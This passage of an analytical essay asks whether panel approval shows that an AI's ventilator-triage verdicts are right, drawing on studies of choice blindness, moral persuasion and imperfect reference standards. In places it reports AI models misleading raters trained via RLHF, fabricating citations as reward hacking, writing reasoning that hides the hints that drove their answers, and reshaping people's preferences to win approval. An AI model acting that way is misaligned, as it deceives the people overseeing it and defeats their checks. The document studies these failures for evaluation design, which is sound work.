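There are strong reasons to doubt these numbers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings never received the story. When they fixed both problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

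The flaw makes the experiment a poor guide to ordinary training, but perhaps a better guide to moral questions. In the flawed version, the model that assigned rewards could judge an argument only by how convincing it sounded. Once the flaw was fixed, the model could check the argument against the story, and accurate answers did better. A hospital panel can check a survival estimate against the records, but it has nothing comparable for checking a claim about the value of a future year of life.

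*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar problem. A made-up reference can pass for a real one until somebody tries to find it, and developers who collect ratings usually skip that costly search. Before the panel meets, someone at the hospital should look up every study that either justification cites.

### Advice in moral dilemmas

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether giving reasons makes moral advice more influential. They asked 1,269 people about the trolley case in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would save five others. Everyone first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The researchers varied whether the advice favored or opposed pushing, whether it included an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

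| Advice | Would push, when advised to | Would push, when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| From a moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| From a moral adviser, without one | 78% | 19% |
| From ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| From ChatGPT, without one | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, but the argument made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant, so they accept any advice as a way out and come up with their reasons afterwards. The arguments were only a few sentences long and came from an early chatbot, so better ones might well have had an effect. Still, removing the AI's justification from the file may not protect a panel, because the verdict alone may be enough to sway it.

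More recent experiments have used conversations. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from overall consequences. They had 124 participants discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. Each group moved towards its own chatbot's principles. Two weeks later, the rule-based chatbot's group still scored higher on rule-based thinking (*d* = 0.53), and the other group on utilitarian thinking (*d* = 0.73). Both groups discussed the same dilemmas, so if a dilemma had a right answer and the chatbots led the groups to opposite answers, at least one group followed an argument to a wrong answer.

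People may not notice that an argument has changed their moral judgment. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot shifted the moral ratings of 53 people towards strictness in some scenarios and leniency in others. Participants were unaware of its purpose and found it no more convincing than a control chatbot that did not change their ratings. Asking panel members whether they felt manipulated would be a poor check. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a trolley case after an AI argued against it. That study did not test human counterarguments, so the AI's contribution is uncertain.

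None of these studies set out to test ethicists or clinicians. Volokh may be right that seasoned professionals resist persuasion better than the public, but changes in the order and wording of a case swayed professional philosophers at least as much as other academics. The simplest protection is for each panel member to write down a verdict from the bare facts before reading anyone else's. The hospital can then count how many members switch after reading the justifications, and in which direction.

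### Defending a verdict that was never one's own

People can also argue for a view they never held. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had participants rate moral statements on a paper survey. A concealed slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements, so that the ratings expressed the opposite opinion. When participants went back over their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one of the two changes. Many gave coherent arguments for the position they had rejected moments earlier. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

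Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the same thing in people comparing AI answers, the work that human-feedback training depends on. Fifty participants picked the better of two responses and then explained their choice on a page that sometimes showed the response they had rejected instead. They failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant rejected a response that described Lucifer as a planet, then praised it for being "specific and accurate".

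*Depolarizing American voters* (2020) proposes one explanation, that people treat their recorded answers as behaviour and infer their reasons from it. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that participants can detect a swap without reporting it. This makes little difference to a hospital, since a reviewer who notices a mistake and signs anyway leaves the same record as one who misses it.

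These choice blindness experiments show that a fluent defence of a view is weak evidence of where the view came from. A reviewer who explains at length why the woman should have had the ventilator may only be reconstructing the AI's reasons, so the hospital should not count that explanation as independent support. The experiments are not evidence that an AI's argument changes moral views, because nobody argued with the participants.

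If staff use an AI to draft the panel's report, members could end up signing reasons, or even verdicts, that were not theirs. Wu suggests having evaluators commit to explicit criteria before they choose. The hospital could print each member's original criteria and vote beside the draft, so any mismatch is easy to see.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The AI's own account of its verdict may be equally unreliable. Volokh accepts this and asks an AI judge only to give reasons that support its result, not to explain why it reached it, because the true explanation might be a long series of calculations that would mean nothing to a reader. He adds that human judges often can't tell why they reached a judgment either.

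Researchers can test an AI's account of its reasoning by changing something that should be irrelevant. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning read as though the model had worked out the answer without help.

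Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found a similar fault without planting any hints. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. More capable models clearly do better on this test, although it has the advantage that only opposite answers can be consistent.

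Moral verdicts also depend on things a justification is unlikely to mention. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on everyday disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits to the text had little effect, but telling the story from another person's point of view changed many verdicts. Changes to the instructions and the required answer format reversed verdicts most often. Even when the answer format led a model to blame someone, its justification will cite moral reasons such as promises and hurt feelings.

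Asking for an explanation after the decision makes things worse. Wu had 15 models choose between two responses, then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models almost always corrected this false claim, but the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine, accepted it 1.5 per cent of the time when it could give reasons with its first choice, but 52 per cent of the time when Wu stopped it from doing so. In a pilot test, another model defended the response it had just criticised.

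If an AI were asked six months later why it chose the woman, it could similarly give a post-hoc justification, meaning reasons it composed after the decision that may not be why it made that decision. If someone told it that it had chosen the man, it might defend that choice too.

### Holding the AI to its first reasons

American courts have long faced this problem with government agencies, whose lawyers can often think of a better reason for a decision than the officials did. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility holding company bought the company's preferred shares while reorganising it. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange these for shares in the new company because it believed earlier court rulings forbade the exchange. The Supreme Court decided that the rulings did not. The Commission also defended its order by citing its experience of reorganisations,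 but the Court refused to uphold the order on a ground the Commission had not relied on when issuing it.

*DHS v. Regents* (2020) applied the rule to a programme that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the United States as children. The acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended it in 2017 because the attorney general considered it unlawful. After opponents sued, her successor wrote a memorandum with further reasons. The Supreme Court disregarded the reasons that were new. The department could explain its original reasoning more fully, or make a new decision and defend that, but it could not attach new reasons to the old decision.

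In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court did not believe the reason an official had given at the time of his decision. The commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court called the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

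To follow *Chenery*, the hospital would save the AI's verdict and justification when the AI gives them, along with the file it used and the model version. The panel would see only that justification, and the committee would likewise have to rely on its minutes from the same night. If staff asked the AI for a fuller explanation and got new reasons, the panel would treat those reasons as part of a new verdict, as in *Regents*. This would stop the AI's supporters from improving its case once they know what the panel is likely to ask.

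But a reason given at the time of a decision can still be a rationalisation. A program built on Volokh's rule would record its most persuasive justification immediately and so satisfy *Chenery* every time. The *Chenery* rule may also make little difference to the outcome. The Commission reconsidered the managers' shares, reached the same result on the basis of its own experience, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947.

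In the census case, the judges could tell that the stated reason was not the real one because they had internal emails and testimony. With an AI, the hospital can go further and rerun the decision with different facts. The AI said that the woman's 45 further years of life outweighed the man's earlier arrival and better chance of survival. If the hospital changed the 45 to 12, the same as the man's, she would have no advantage on any point the AI mentioned, so the ventilator should go to the man. If the AI still chose her, the reason it gave did not decide the case. If it switched to the man, the years evidently mattered, although something it left out might have mattered as well.

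How much this matters depends on what the hospital wants to know. The panel can use a sound argument for giving the woman the ventilator to judge that one verdict, even if the argument is a rationalisation, because an argument's origin doesn't affect its soundness. But if the hospital wants to know whether to trust the AI with next year's patients, the panel's approval of the AI's reasons is a guide only if those reasons actually determine what the AI decides.

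### Arguing both sides

The hospital can measure how much a justification contributes to approval by selecting, say, 40 discordant cases and having the AI write the best justification it can for each verdict. Each of the five panel members reads the file and one of the two justifications, chosen at random, then says who should have had the ventilator. Let *a* be the share of votes for the AI's original choice when the justification supports it, and *b* the share when the justification supports the other patient. The difference, *a* − *b*, is the share of votes that follow the argument, provided that nobody votes against an argument merely because the AI made it.

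The trolley experiment already has this form. When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70 per cent of people would push the stranger if it advised them to, and 27 per cent would if it advised them not to. On the same assumption, regardless of the advice, 27 per cent would have pushed him and 30 per cent would have refused. The remaining 43 per cent followed the advice.

If the hospital's figures were 80 and 50 per cent, the AI could have won 30 points of its 80 per cent approval rate equally well for the opposite verdict. With 100 independent votes on each side, the margin of error on that difference would be about 13 points either way. A 30-point gap would be clear evidence, but a 10-point gap would need a larger test.

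Panel members are sometimes right to follow an argument. If the justification for the man points out an entry in the file that they had missed, they ought to take it into account. The hospital can reduce this problem by giving every panel member a list of the relevant facts first, so that the justifications differ mainly in how they weigh those facts. It should also include a few cases with an obvious answer, such as a patient who could not benefit from the ventilator. If a panel accepts a wrong answer from the AI in those cases, it cannot be relied on in harder ones.

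The AI might also write a weaker case for the verdict it had rejected. The panel would then follow that argument less often, and the gap would understate how well the AI could defend a wrong verdict if it had chosen one. An independent reader could compare the quality of the two justifications before the test. A skilled human advocate could also write justifications for both verdicts, which would show whether the AI sways the panel more than a person does.

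Volokh's proposal includes a version that would give reviewers some of this protection in every case. A judge asks the program for an opinion supporting each possible result, reads them all, and adopts the one that persuades her, so she sees the best case against the verdict she is about to endorse. In his next version, the program compares the opinions and shows her only the winner, which saves her time but hides how close the others came. The hospital could let some panel members read both justifications and compare their votes with those of members who read only one. The results would also help estimate the panel's false endorsement rate, the share of wrong verdicts the panel approves.

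## Whether later approval shows that a choice was right

Suppose the hospital's panel isn't swayed by persuasive writing, doesn't know what happened to the patients, and still prefers the AI's verdict. What its approval shows depends partly on what makes a moral verdict right, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Approval as evidence and approval as the standard

On the evidential reading, there is a fact about who should have had the ventilator that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and the panel's endorsement is evidence of that fact. On the constitutive reading, a verdict is right because suitably informed and impartial people would approve of it, so there is no separate fact for the panel to detect.

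The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains a similar contrast using the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's terms. A substantive realist thinks that a procedure for answering moral questions is correct because it tracks truths that exist independently of it. A procedural realist thinks that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Korsgaard is a procedural realist, and her view is a form of constructivism, which holds that any moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions.

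The panel's approval is evidence of an independent fact about which verdicts are right only if the panel approves right verdicts more often than wrong ones. Suppose it approves 70 per cent of right verdicts and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If the AI's verdict was equally likely to be right or wrong before the review, approval raises the probability that it is right to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or 64 per cent. If the panel also approved 70 per cent of wrong verdicts, the probability would stay at 50 per cent. The hospital can't measure these rates on hard cases because it has no independent way to tell which verdicts are right.

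On the constitutive reading, the people whose approval makes a verdict right cannot be mistaken about it, but no real panel has that authority because none consists of such people. In 1952, Roderick Firth defined moral terms by the reactions of an "ideal observer", and he wrote that any plausible description of one would be "a partial description of God". According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

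In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe thinks this observer is too remote from human beings to guide them. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a well-informed bystander with no stake in the matter, whom people learn to imagine by seeing themselves as others see them. Even on this account, a real community that does not meet these conditions has no authority to set the standard.

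Real people may still be able to predict what an ideal observer would approve. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, compares this to predicting how a bat will react, which doesn't require echolocation. People make better predictions if they learn the relevant facts and let others point out their biases. On this account, the panel's approval is a fallible prediction, and the hospital has to ask how reliable it is, just as it would on the evidential reading. The two readings disagree about whether a perfectly informed and impartial panel could be wrong, but no real hospital panel meets that standard.

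Ideal observers might also disagree with one another. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, considers the possibility that they would agree on only some moral issues. If they would disagree about how much future years of life should count, then on the constitutive reading, the ventilator case may have no single right answer, even if the panel is unanimous.

### Being glad of a wrong choice

People often make decisions by asking what they will later be glad to have done. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie. She knew that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This looks like good reasoning, but the same pattern can support bad decisions. A girl of 14 who has decided to conceive a child could argue:

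1. If I conceive now, I will later prefer to have done so. That preference will be reasonable and will not rest on misleading evidence.
2. If I can foresee that I will reasonably prefer something later, when I will be no worse placed to judge it, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to conceive.
4. So I should conceive.

Harman thinks the girl should wait until she is more mature, but accepts premise 1. The young mother will love her child, and can reasonably prefer that the child exists even if she recognises that things would have been better overall if she had waited. So premise 2, which Harman calls Reflection for Desires, must be false. The girl's preference can change without her learning anything new about the merits of the choice, because she will come to love someone who doesn't exist yet. She can't use that love as a reason before she has a child.

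A parallel principle about beliefs is more plausible than the one about preferences. A belief is always meant to be true, so someone who knows that she will have a well-founded belief tomorrow has a good reason to adopt it today. Preferences are different because they can reasonably depend on whom a person loves, which changes over time.

Harman's other main example is a couple who decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. Twenty years later they are glad they did, because they love the person he has become and cannot wish he were utterly different. Harman believes they should have chosen the implant, but concedes this is controversial. The case of the teenager is enough on its own to refute premise 2.

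If the girl waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad of that choice too, so her future gladness cannot tell her what to do. Her mistake goes beyond overlooking this, because even someone who chooses whatever would make them *more* glad can make the worse choice. Harman gives the example of Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. But if Mary had the child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad that she had been prudent.

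Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. In her example, she would be glad that she had worked on her paper because working was the better choice. Later gladness is therefore a reason to think a choice was right, but other facts can defeat that reason. For example, the gladness may rest on misleading evidence or come from an attachment that the choice itself created.

Suppose the hospital had followed the AI and the woman had recovered. The nurses who looked after her for a month would be glad that she was alive. They would have been just as glad for the man if he had received the ventilator and lived. Unlike outcome bias, this gladness isn't an error, so warning the nurses about it would not correct it. The hospital should keep them off the panel instead.

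The nurses could still give the panel useful testimony. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rationally rely on testimony about what parenthood is worth. She discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. The hospital could reduce this problem by asking the nurses what recovery is like for patients on a ventilator, but not whether the right patient got the ventilator.

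### Consent after the fact

Later approval might make a choice permissible, rather than show that it was right. Philosophers have debated this in discussing paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. In 1972, Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will eventually see that the restrictions were wise.

Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, sides with Dworkin's critics. Consent permits something that would otherwise be wrong, so it has to come before the act. Gunderson borrows Tziporah Kasachkoff's example that if someone steals your property and you later approve, the theft does not become a loan. Rights would protect people poorly if everyone had to wait to see whether the victim eventually waived them.

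Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that the critics confuse consent with gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside the bag. You may be glad he did it and still demand payment for the bag. In Chwang's view, consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up the right to complain or seek compensation, and a person can do that before or after the event. He argues that the usual objections to subsequent consent apply equally to consent given in advance. For example, a brainwasher could produce either kind, and neither would count, because brainwashing bypasses the victim's reason.

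Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, is more sceptical. She discusses Jessica, who was about to go on a rope swing over a canyon and asked her boyfriend to push her off the cliff if she lost her nerve. At the edge she repeatedly told him not to, but he pushed her, and afterwards she was glad. Sun argues that he wronged her because she had withdrawn her consent. If Sun is right, neither Jessica's earlier request nor her later gladness made it acceptable to ignore her refusal.

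Even if Chwang is right, the panel can't give this sort of consent. If the hospital had taken away the man's ventilator and he had survived, he might have waived his complaint, but five reviewers could not waive it for him. Chwang's point about brainwashing is still relevant to the reviewers' approval. How much even a sincere approval should count depends partly on how it came about.

### Decisions that produce their own approval

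A decision can also change the people who will judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. Developers usually represent what a person wants with a single fixed reward function, which gives each of an AI's actions a score. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's "cognitive state" *θ*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI's actions can alter. Someone then has to choose whose scores to use: those of the person before, during or after the AI's influence. In a simple case with *H* actions, scoring by final preferences means choosing the actions *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*H*</sub> that maximise

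*R*<sub>final</sub>(*a*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *R*<sub>final</sub>(*a*<sub>*H*</sub>),

where *R*<sub>final</sub> is the reward function the person has at the end.

In their example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. One showing is enough to turn him into a believer. Bob's original preferences give each showing a score of −100, while a believer's give it +100. If doing nothing always scores 0, the totals over three steps are:

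| Preferences used for scoring | Show conspiracy theories three times | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the moment of each action | +100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +300 | 0 |

An AI that maximises the score from Bob's final preferences will convert him. Bob will sincerely approve, but only because the AI has changed his preferences. Carroll and colleagues say that scoring by final preferences gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. They say this resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people rate the answers after reading them.

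Going back to the original preferences doesn't solve the problem in general. If Bob is already a believer at the start, an AI that follows those preferences will keep him one, and will convert him again if he ever changes his mind. We also can't tell from the numbers which preferences deserve to count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence seems desirable, such as one in which Bob is a boy who hates piano practice and comes to love it.

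They compare eight scoring rules and find that each one can either reward unwanted influence or make an AI too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious rules lets an AI act only if the result would be at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, this rule allows the AI only to do nothing.

The hospital could face the same problem if it used its AI for several years. Doctors who trained there would learn triage partly from the AI's recommendations and might come to think it obvious that future years of life should count. If they later joined the panel, they would approve more of the AI's verdicts, including the wrong ones that follow from that assumption.

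Having reviewers from a similar hospital that had never used the AI judge its decisions would be a useful check. Carroll and colleagues consider a comparable rule, which scores an AI's actions by the preferences people would have had without it. But this approach gives the AI no credit for improving doctors' judgment, and those who worked with it may have changed their minds because they learned something from it.

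### Progress or drift

Slavery is a hard case for anyone who distrusts later approval, because almost everyone now approves of its abolition and few would call this merely a change of taste. But people in every age, including those who approved of slavery, tend to approve of their own values.

Even if a society's values change at random, every generation can see its history as steady improvement leading up to itself. Suppose values move one step left or right along a line in each generation, at random, and people judge their ancestors by how close those ancestors came to present values. After *k* generations, the typical distance (the root mean square) is √*k* steps. People will therefore find their ancestors of 16 generations ago about four steps away from present values, those of four generations ago two steps away, and their parents one.

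We can distinguish moral progress from a mere change in opinion only by looking at how people came to approve of a choice. Ben-Moshe notes that a slaveholding society could have its own impartial spectator, who judges fairly between slaveholders but leaves slaves out of consideration. A universal spectator considers everyone the action affects, and so condemns slavery. This argument does not depend on whether most people approve of slavery.

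Approval also counts for more if it survives open argument. Kawall quotes the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who considers dialogue the most important way to remove bias because people often cannot see their own. Defenders of slavery seldom tested their view this way. Enslaved people could rarely object safely, and from 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without debate. Approval of abolition has lasted in societies where people are free to argue against it and the descendants of enslaved people can take part.

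A sceptic can reply that these conditions are modern values too. Someone who thinks slaves do not count morally will see no reason to listen to them. This objection is strong against the universal spectator, because the requirement to consider everyone equally comes close to assuming that slavery is wrong. It is weaker against accurate information and freedom to dissent, because people could in principle hear all the facts and arguments and still defend slavery. Very few do, which is some evidence that the change was more than drift, though free societies can also share a blind spot.

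### A verdict that experts reject now

Suppose the hospital's AI begins to ignore which patient arrived first. Its justification is that early arrivals are mostly people who live nearby or own a car. Four of the five panel members reject the decision because they think a queue is fair. The AI's supporters answer that future panels will approve of it.

Professional Go players began to study and adopt moves first discovered by AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human players (Lu 2026, *Meta-ethics and AI*). Those wins gave them a reason to reconsider its moves whether or not anyone approved of them, but the hospital's AI has no such record in ethics.

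The mere possibility that people will later accept an AI's verdict should not count in the AI's favor, since supporters could claim this for any rejected verdict, including the opposite one. Gunderson adds that we can seldom predict what future generations will approve, because we don't know how their culture and technology will develop or how their moral debates will turn out.

The panel should therefore record the verdict as rejected, along with what would change its members' minds. In this case, the hospital can check the claim about early arrivals against patients' addresses and a short survey about car ownership. If the AI turns out to be right, the members have a reason to reconsider now, without waiting for a more sympathetic generation.

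If opinion does shift years later, the hospital should try to find out why. Asking the reviewers whether they have become wiser would not settle the question, since a good story can affect that judgment too, as the moral graph researchers acknowledged. Suppose approval of the AI's rule rises from 20 to 70 per cent among the hospital's own reviewers but stays at 20 per cent at a hospital that never used the AI. Researchers could show reviewers at the second hospital the data on arrival times, without showing them the AI's essay or telling them that opinion had changed elsewhere. If approval there rises to 65 per cent, the data probably explain most of the shift. If it stays near 20 per cent, familiarity is a more likely explanation, although years of working with the rule may also have taught doctors something the arrival times don't show.

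## From approval to the claim that the AI is better

To make counting possible, suppose every case the hospital reviews has two options, one of which is right. The hospital can then ask how its AI would score if it were better than the committee, and whether a worse AI could get the same score.

### The panel as a ceiling

A panel used as the reference standard limits the AI's score in the same way as Hasday's higher court does. If the panel is right 85 per cent of the time, an AI that is always right will score 85, while one that copies the panel will score 100. An AI that scores above 85 must share some of the panel's mistakes, so a higher score beyond that point is a bad sign.

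The ceiling can be much lower when the reviewers are looking for something rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions went against a patient's stated wishes. The panel spots 90 of these and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. An AI that catches 98 per cent of the violations, and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the rest, will flag about 89 of the panel's 135 cases. Judged against the panel, it will seem to miss a third of the violations, though it misses only one in 50. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a similar medical example, in which a test that detects 98 per cent of ill people appears to detect only 67.1 per cent.

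The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about this problem in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests. A new test will agree poorly with an imperfect standard if the test is bad, but also if it is better than the standard. According to the FDA, no statistical method can distinguish these two cases from the comparison alone.

If the hospital knew the panel's accuracy *h*, it could correct the score by rearranging the formula for agreement with a higher court. When the AI and the panel agree in a share *A* of cases and their errors are independent, the AI's true accuracy is

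*p* = (*A* + *h* − 1) / (2*h* − 1).

With *h* at 0.85, an AI that agrees with the panel in 74.5 per cent of cases is right in 85 per cent. *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test* (Habibzadeh, 2022) works through a medical version. The new test detects 71 per cent of the cases that are positive on an established test, but correcting for the established test's known errors raises the estimated share of ill people it detects to 95 per cent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly accounts for an AI judge's error rates when estimating how well other models perform.

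The correction fails if the AI and the panel tend to make the same mistakes. For the AI that copies the panel, the formula gives an accuracy of 121 per cent, which is impossible, so the error is at least visible. The failure is more worrying when an AI is right 85 per cent of the time and shares half its errors with the panel. They then agree in 85 per cent of cases, and the formula gives the AI an accuracy of 100 per cent.

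### What one endorsement is worth

A panel's endorsement multiplies the odds that a verdict is right by the ratio of the panel's approval rate for right verdicts to its approval rate for wrong ones. If the panel approves 80 per cent of right verdicts and 20 per cent of wrong ones, this ratio is 4, so endorsement raises a verdict's chance of being right from 50 to 80 per cent.

A more lenient panel might approve 90 per cent of right verdicts and 50 per cent of wrong ones. Its ratio is 1.8, so its approval raises the probability that a verdict is right from 50 per cent to only 64 per cent. It approves more of the right verdicts than the stricter panel does, but its approval is weaker evidence because its false endorsement rate is so high. Its rejection is slightly stronger evidence, lowering the probability from 50 per cent to 17 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the stricter panel.

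How often the AI is right to begin with also matters. In routine cases where it is already known to be right 95 per cent of the time, the lenient panel's approval raises the probability that a decision is right to 97 per cent, so the hospital should credit the panel with only the two-point increase.

Several weak endorsements can add up to strong evidence. If five lenient panels approve the same verdict and their errors are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.8 to the fifth power, or about 19, which raises a 50 per cent probability to 95 per cent. Five human panels would be expensive, so a hospital might be tempted to use AI judges instead.

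Studies of AI judges show how much this relies on independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten language models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r* are worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

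Using better models doesn't eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found particularly strong dependence among highly accurate judges, even those from different companies. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

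### A thousand cases

Suppose the AI and the committee each decide the same 1,000 cases. Each is right in 800, and their errors are independent. Each case has only two options, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is right. This happens in 320 cases, which go to the panel. The lenient panel, perhaps because the AI writes persuasively, sides with the AI in 90 per cent of the cases where the AI is right and 50 per cent of those where it is wrong.

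| Who is right | Cases | Panel sides with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 640 | Not reviewed |
| Only the AI | 160 | 144 |
| Only the committee | 160 | 80 |
| Neither | 40 | Not reviewed |

The panel prefers the AI's verdict in 224 of 320 cases, or 70 per cent. The AI and the hospital's committee have equally good judgment, but the hospital would probably conclude from this result that the AI's is better. A significance test would not correct the error, since a panel that tossed a coin for each case would almost never produce such a lopsided result. Reviewing more cases would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong conclusion.

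With this panel, even a much worse AI would win.

| AI's accuracy (committee's is 80%) | Discordant cases | Panel sides with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 260 | 78% |
| 80% | 320 | 70% |
| 60% | 440 | 61% |
| 50% | 500 | 58% |

The AI in the last row is no more accurate than a coin toss, yet the panel prefers its verdict in 58 per cent of disputes. Any AI's expected score with this panel is at least 50 per cent, because the panel sides with the AI half the time even when it is wrong.

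The panel's votes could still help the hospital treat patients better, even though they mislead it about whether the AI or the committee is the better decider. The panel picks the right verdict in 224 of the disputed cases, choosing the AI's in 144 and the committee's in 80. If the hospital followed the panel whenever the two disagreed, it would be right in 864 cases out of 1,000, more than either the AI or the committee alone.

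If the panel recognised right verdicts equally well from either side, backing the AI in 90 per cent of the cases where it was right and 10 per cent of those where it was wrong, the AI would win exactly half the disputes. When comparing the AI with humans, the panel's overall accuracy matters less than whether it errs as often in the AI's favour as against it.

The panel never sees the 40 cases in which neither was right. These cases count equally against both, so they don't affect which is right more often. But they are a fifth of each one's mistakes, and nobody will notice them.

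### Rechecking only the disagreements

Laboratories have tried the same kind of review with diagnostic tests. In discrepant analysis, they compare a new test with an imperfect established one, then run a third test, called the resolver, on the samples where the two disagree. Some investigators then revise the original results by assuming that both tests were right wherever they agreed and using the resolver's result for the other samples.

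The FDA illustrates the problem with 220 invented patients, 51 of whom have the disease. The new test and the established one agree on 211 of them. A perfect resolver settles the other nine and sides with the new test in eight. The new test then matches the revised results for 219 of the 220 patients and seems to detect 45 of 46 ill patients, or 98 per cent. It really detects 44 of 51, or 86 per cent. The two tests had agreed on the wrong result for seven patients, including six ill patients whom both missed.

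Revising results this way can only raise the new test's apparent agreement, because disagreements can become agreements but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even a coin toss as the resolver would improve the figure. In the hospital's 1,000 cases, the AI agrees with the committee 68 per cent of the time, and resolving the disagreements by coin toss would raise its apparent accuracy to about 84 per cent. The lenient panel would raise it to 90.4 per cent and put the committee's at 77.6 per cent, although the AI and the committee are each right 80 per cent of the time.

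A perfect resolver can show which test is right more often but, according to the FDA, not how much more often. In the example, the established test makes eight mistakes for every one by the new test when the two disagree, but across all cases it makes 15 mistakes and the new test makes eight.

The argument for discrepant analysis is that comparing a new test with an imperfect standard is also biased, usually against the new test, and the upward bias of discrepant analysis might roughly cancel this. Hawkins and colleagues show that this can happen but isn't reliable, since either method's estimate may be closer to the truth. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on testing without a perfect standard and describes discrepant analysis as typically not recommended.

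Some laboratories still retest samples when two tests disagree, but draw more careful conclusions. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test matched the new system's result in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers reported this figure but did not use it to change any result, because they could not tell which result was correct. A hospital could likewise report its panel's votes without using them to change any result.

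### Checking one side's extra findings

A review can be even more lopsided if it covers only one kind of disagreement. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested how well three language models identify which of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) are expressed in more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news articles. Nearly 700 human annotators had already labelled the texts.

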